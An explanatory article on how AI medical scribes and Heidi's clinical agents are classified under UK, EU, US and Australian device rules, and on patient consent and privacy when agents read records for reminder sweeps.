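In April 2025, NHS England advised hospitals and practices that a scribe which uses generative AI to summarise a visit is likely to be a medical device, whereas the TGA treats the same function as administrative. In mid-2025, the NHS issued a national notice that, in The Medical Republic's words, "effectively classifies AI scribes as medical devices". The NHS expected suppliers to register with the MHRA in at least Class I, the lowest risk class. Companies assess most Class I software themselves, which is a lighter requirement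 than an outside inspection. The MHRA and NHS England published guidance in July 2026, so a British buyer should check the current text before relying on the 2025 position.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation also starts from the intended purpose. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. An agent that only passes on a GP's words could fall outside the regulation, but one that recommends a test would probably need the independent assessment, even if the GP approves every order.

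Heidi says it uses data from its testing in a surveillance plan under Article 83 of this regulation. That article applies to makers of medical devices, so Heidi presumably treats at least part of its software as a device in Europe. This doesn't settle the software's status in Australia, because the same scribe can count as a device in one country but not in another.

Heidi also says it complies with the EU's AI Act as a "limited risk" system. Under the Act as passed in 2024, AI that is a medical device and needs an independent assessment counts as high-risk. Heidi's description therefore fits a scribe that is not a medical device or is in the lowest device class. If Heidi II's agents fell into Class IIa, the company would need a new assessment under medical device law and possibly a new risk category under the AI Act.

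The United States is more permissive about decision support. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for the administrative support of a health facility from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes software that makes recommendations to health professionals, as long as the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

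This last condition resembles Australia's, but the American law does not exclude AI as such, and software that meets the conditions is not a device at all. Evidence's citations and excerpts would help Heidi meet this condition, but a flag that a visit is "complex" with no reason given would not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, issued a discussion paper in August 2026, but only Congress can change the conditions in the Act.

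### Do these rules explain where Heidi sells its agents?

Heidi has not said why it left the UK and the rest of Europe out of the launch of Heidi II, but device rules are a plausible reason. The UK and the EU define medical devices more broadly, so an agent that Heidi can call administrative in Australia might need an independent assessment in Germany.

Other facts fit this explanation less well. Heidi already sells its scribe in Britain, so it has met the British rules for at least one product. It also launched the agents in Australia eight weeks after Duffy announced compliance action there, which a company choosing its markets by regulatory risk alone might have avoided.

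Language could explain the missing markets in much of Europe, but not the UK. The cause there could be device rules, data protection law, the NHS's safety standards for health software, missing connectors to British EHRs or the order of a staged release. If Heidi later launches in Britain with a new device registration, or with some functions removed, device rules will look like a much more likely cause.

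### Consent from a patient in the room

In Australia, the TGA says health professionals must tell patients when they plan to use a scribe and give them enough information for informed consent. Patients can ask how the practice protects their information, who receives it, and whether the software makes recommendations about their care. They can refuse, or withdraw consent at any time, and the professional should then offer another way to record the visit. State and territory laws on surveillance devices may also apply, because a scribe listens to a private conversation. Some American states, including California, require everyone's consent to record such a conversation.

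Information Age reports concerns that clinics are using AI scribes on patients who do not know about them or do not want them. A patient in pain who has waited three weeks to be seen may also agree to a scribe just to get the appointment started.

The Australian health department says, in advice that newsGP quotes, that informed consent requires patients to understand the benefits and limitations of the technology. With agents, clinicians have more to explain. "This software writes my notes" was a fair description of Heidi in 2024. With Heidi II, the software may also read the patient's past record before the visit, draft a letter to another hospital and add the patient to next month's recall list. A patient could reasonably agree to the note-taking but object to the other tasks.

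A clearer version might be: "Heidi will listen and draft my note. It also reads your record to prepare letters and reminders, which I check. You can say no to either." This takes about ten seconds to say. The last sentence is true only if the practice can turn off each function separately for one patient, which is unclear from Heidi's public descriptions.

### Patients who are absent

A panel sweep involves no conversation or recording, so the usual occasion to ask patients for consent does not arise. The agent may read hundreds of their records at 6 a.m.

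This does not make the sweep unlawful. Australia's Privacy Act lets a practice use health information for the purpose it was collected for, and for a directly related purpose that the patient would reasonably expect. Practices have searched their records for overdue patients for decades, and most people would expect a reminder. In the United States, HIPAA also generally lets a clinic use records for treatment and for running its services without asking the patient each time, if any supplier handling the data has signed the required agreement.

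It is less certain what patients expect of the software. They may assume that the practice's own system sends reminders by looking up a date, as many EHRs do. Having another company's agent read their letters and results to decide who needs a message is different, even if the reminder is the same.

The hardest case is a patient who has already refused. Suppose a woman tells her GP on Friday that she does not want AI in her appointment, and the GP turns the scribe off. On Monday, a Routine searches the whole patient list and reads her record. Nobody asked her about this, and she may believe she opted out. The practice could record refusals in a field that the agent has to check first, but the agent would still need to open that part of her record. Removing her from the list before the agent receives it would be safer.

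The practice could apply the same idea to everyone. If a fixed rule in the EHR checks a list of 900 and finds the 40 children who are overdue for a vaccine, the agent needs to read only those 40 records.

From 10 December 2026, Australian practices must disclose in their privacy policies any use of automated decision-making that significantly affects patients, according to *Is your practice ready?*, advice from the medical insurer Avant. The law covers software that makes such a decision and software that does something substantially and directly related to making it, so a sweep could fall under the rule even with a nurse's approval. Whether a vaccine reminder affects a patient "significantly" is debatable, but leaving someone off a cancer screening list is more likely to count. The disclosure is a general statement in a document that few patients read, and they will not learn from it that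 an agent has opened their record.

Patients may also want to know where their data go. Heidi says it encrypts data, stores them in the patient's region (options vary by contract), and never uses them to train or fine-tune "public AI models". That wording leaves open whether Heidi uses patient data to train its own models, which handle most of its workloads. A practice that wants to promise its patients more than this would need its contract to answer that question clearly.

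In *Off the record*, Digital Rights Watch calls for the law to go further than the new disclosure rule by adding a right to have data erased, a right to withdraw consent, and a compulsory privacy assessment before a clinic starts using a scribe. It also wants the TGA to register scribes as medical devices, whereas the TGA decides function by function.

A practice can do the privacy assessment without waiting for a law. For an immunisation sweep, it would list the data the agent needs, such as dates of birth, vaccination records and contact details. It would then compare that list with what the agent's account can open. An agent that works through the screen with a nurse's login may also be able to open a parent's psychotherapy notes.
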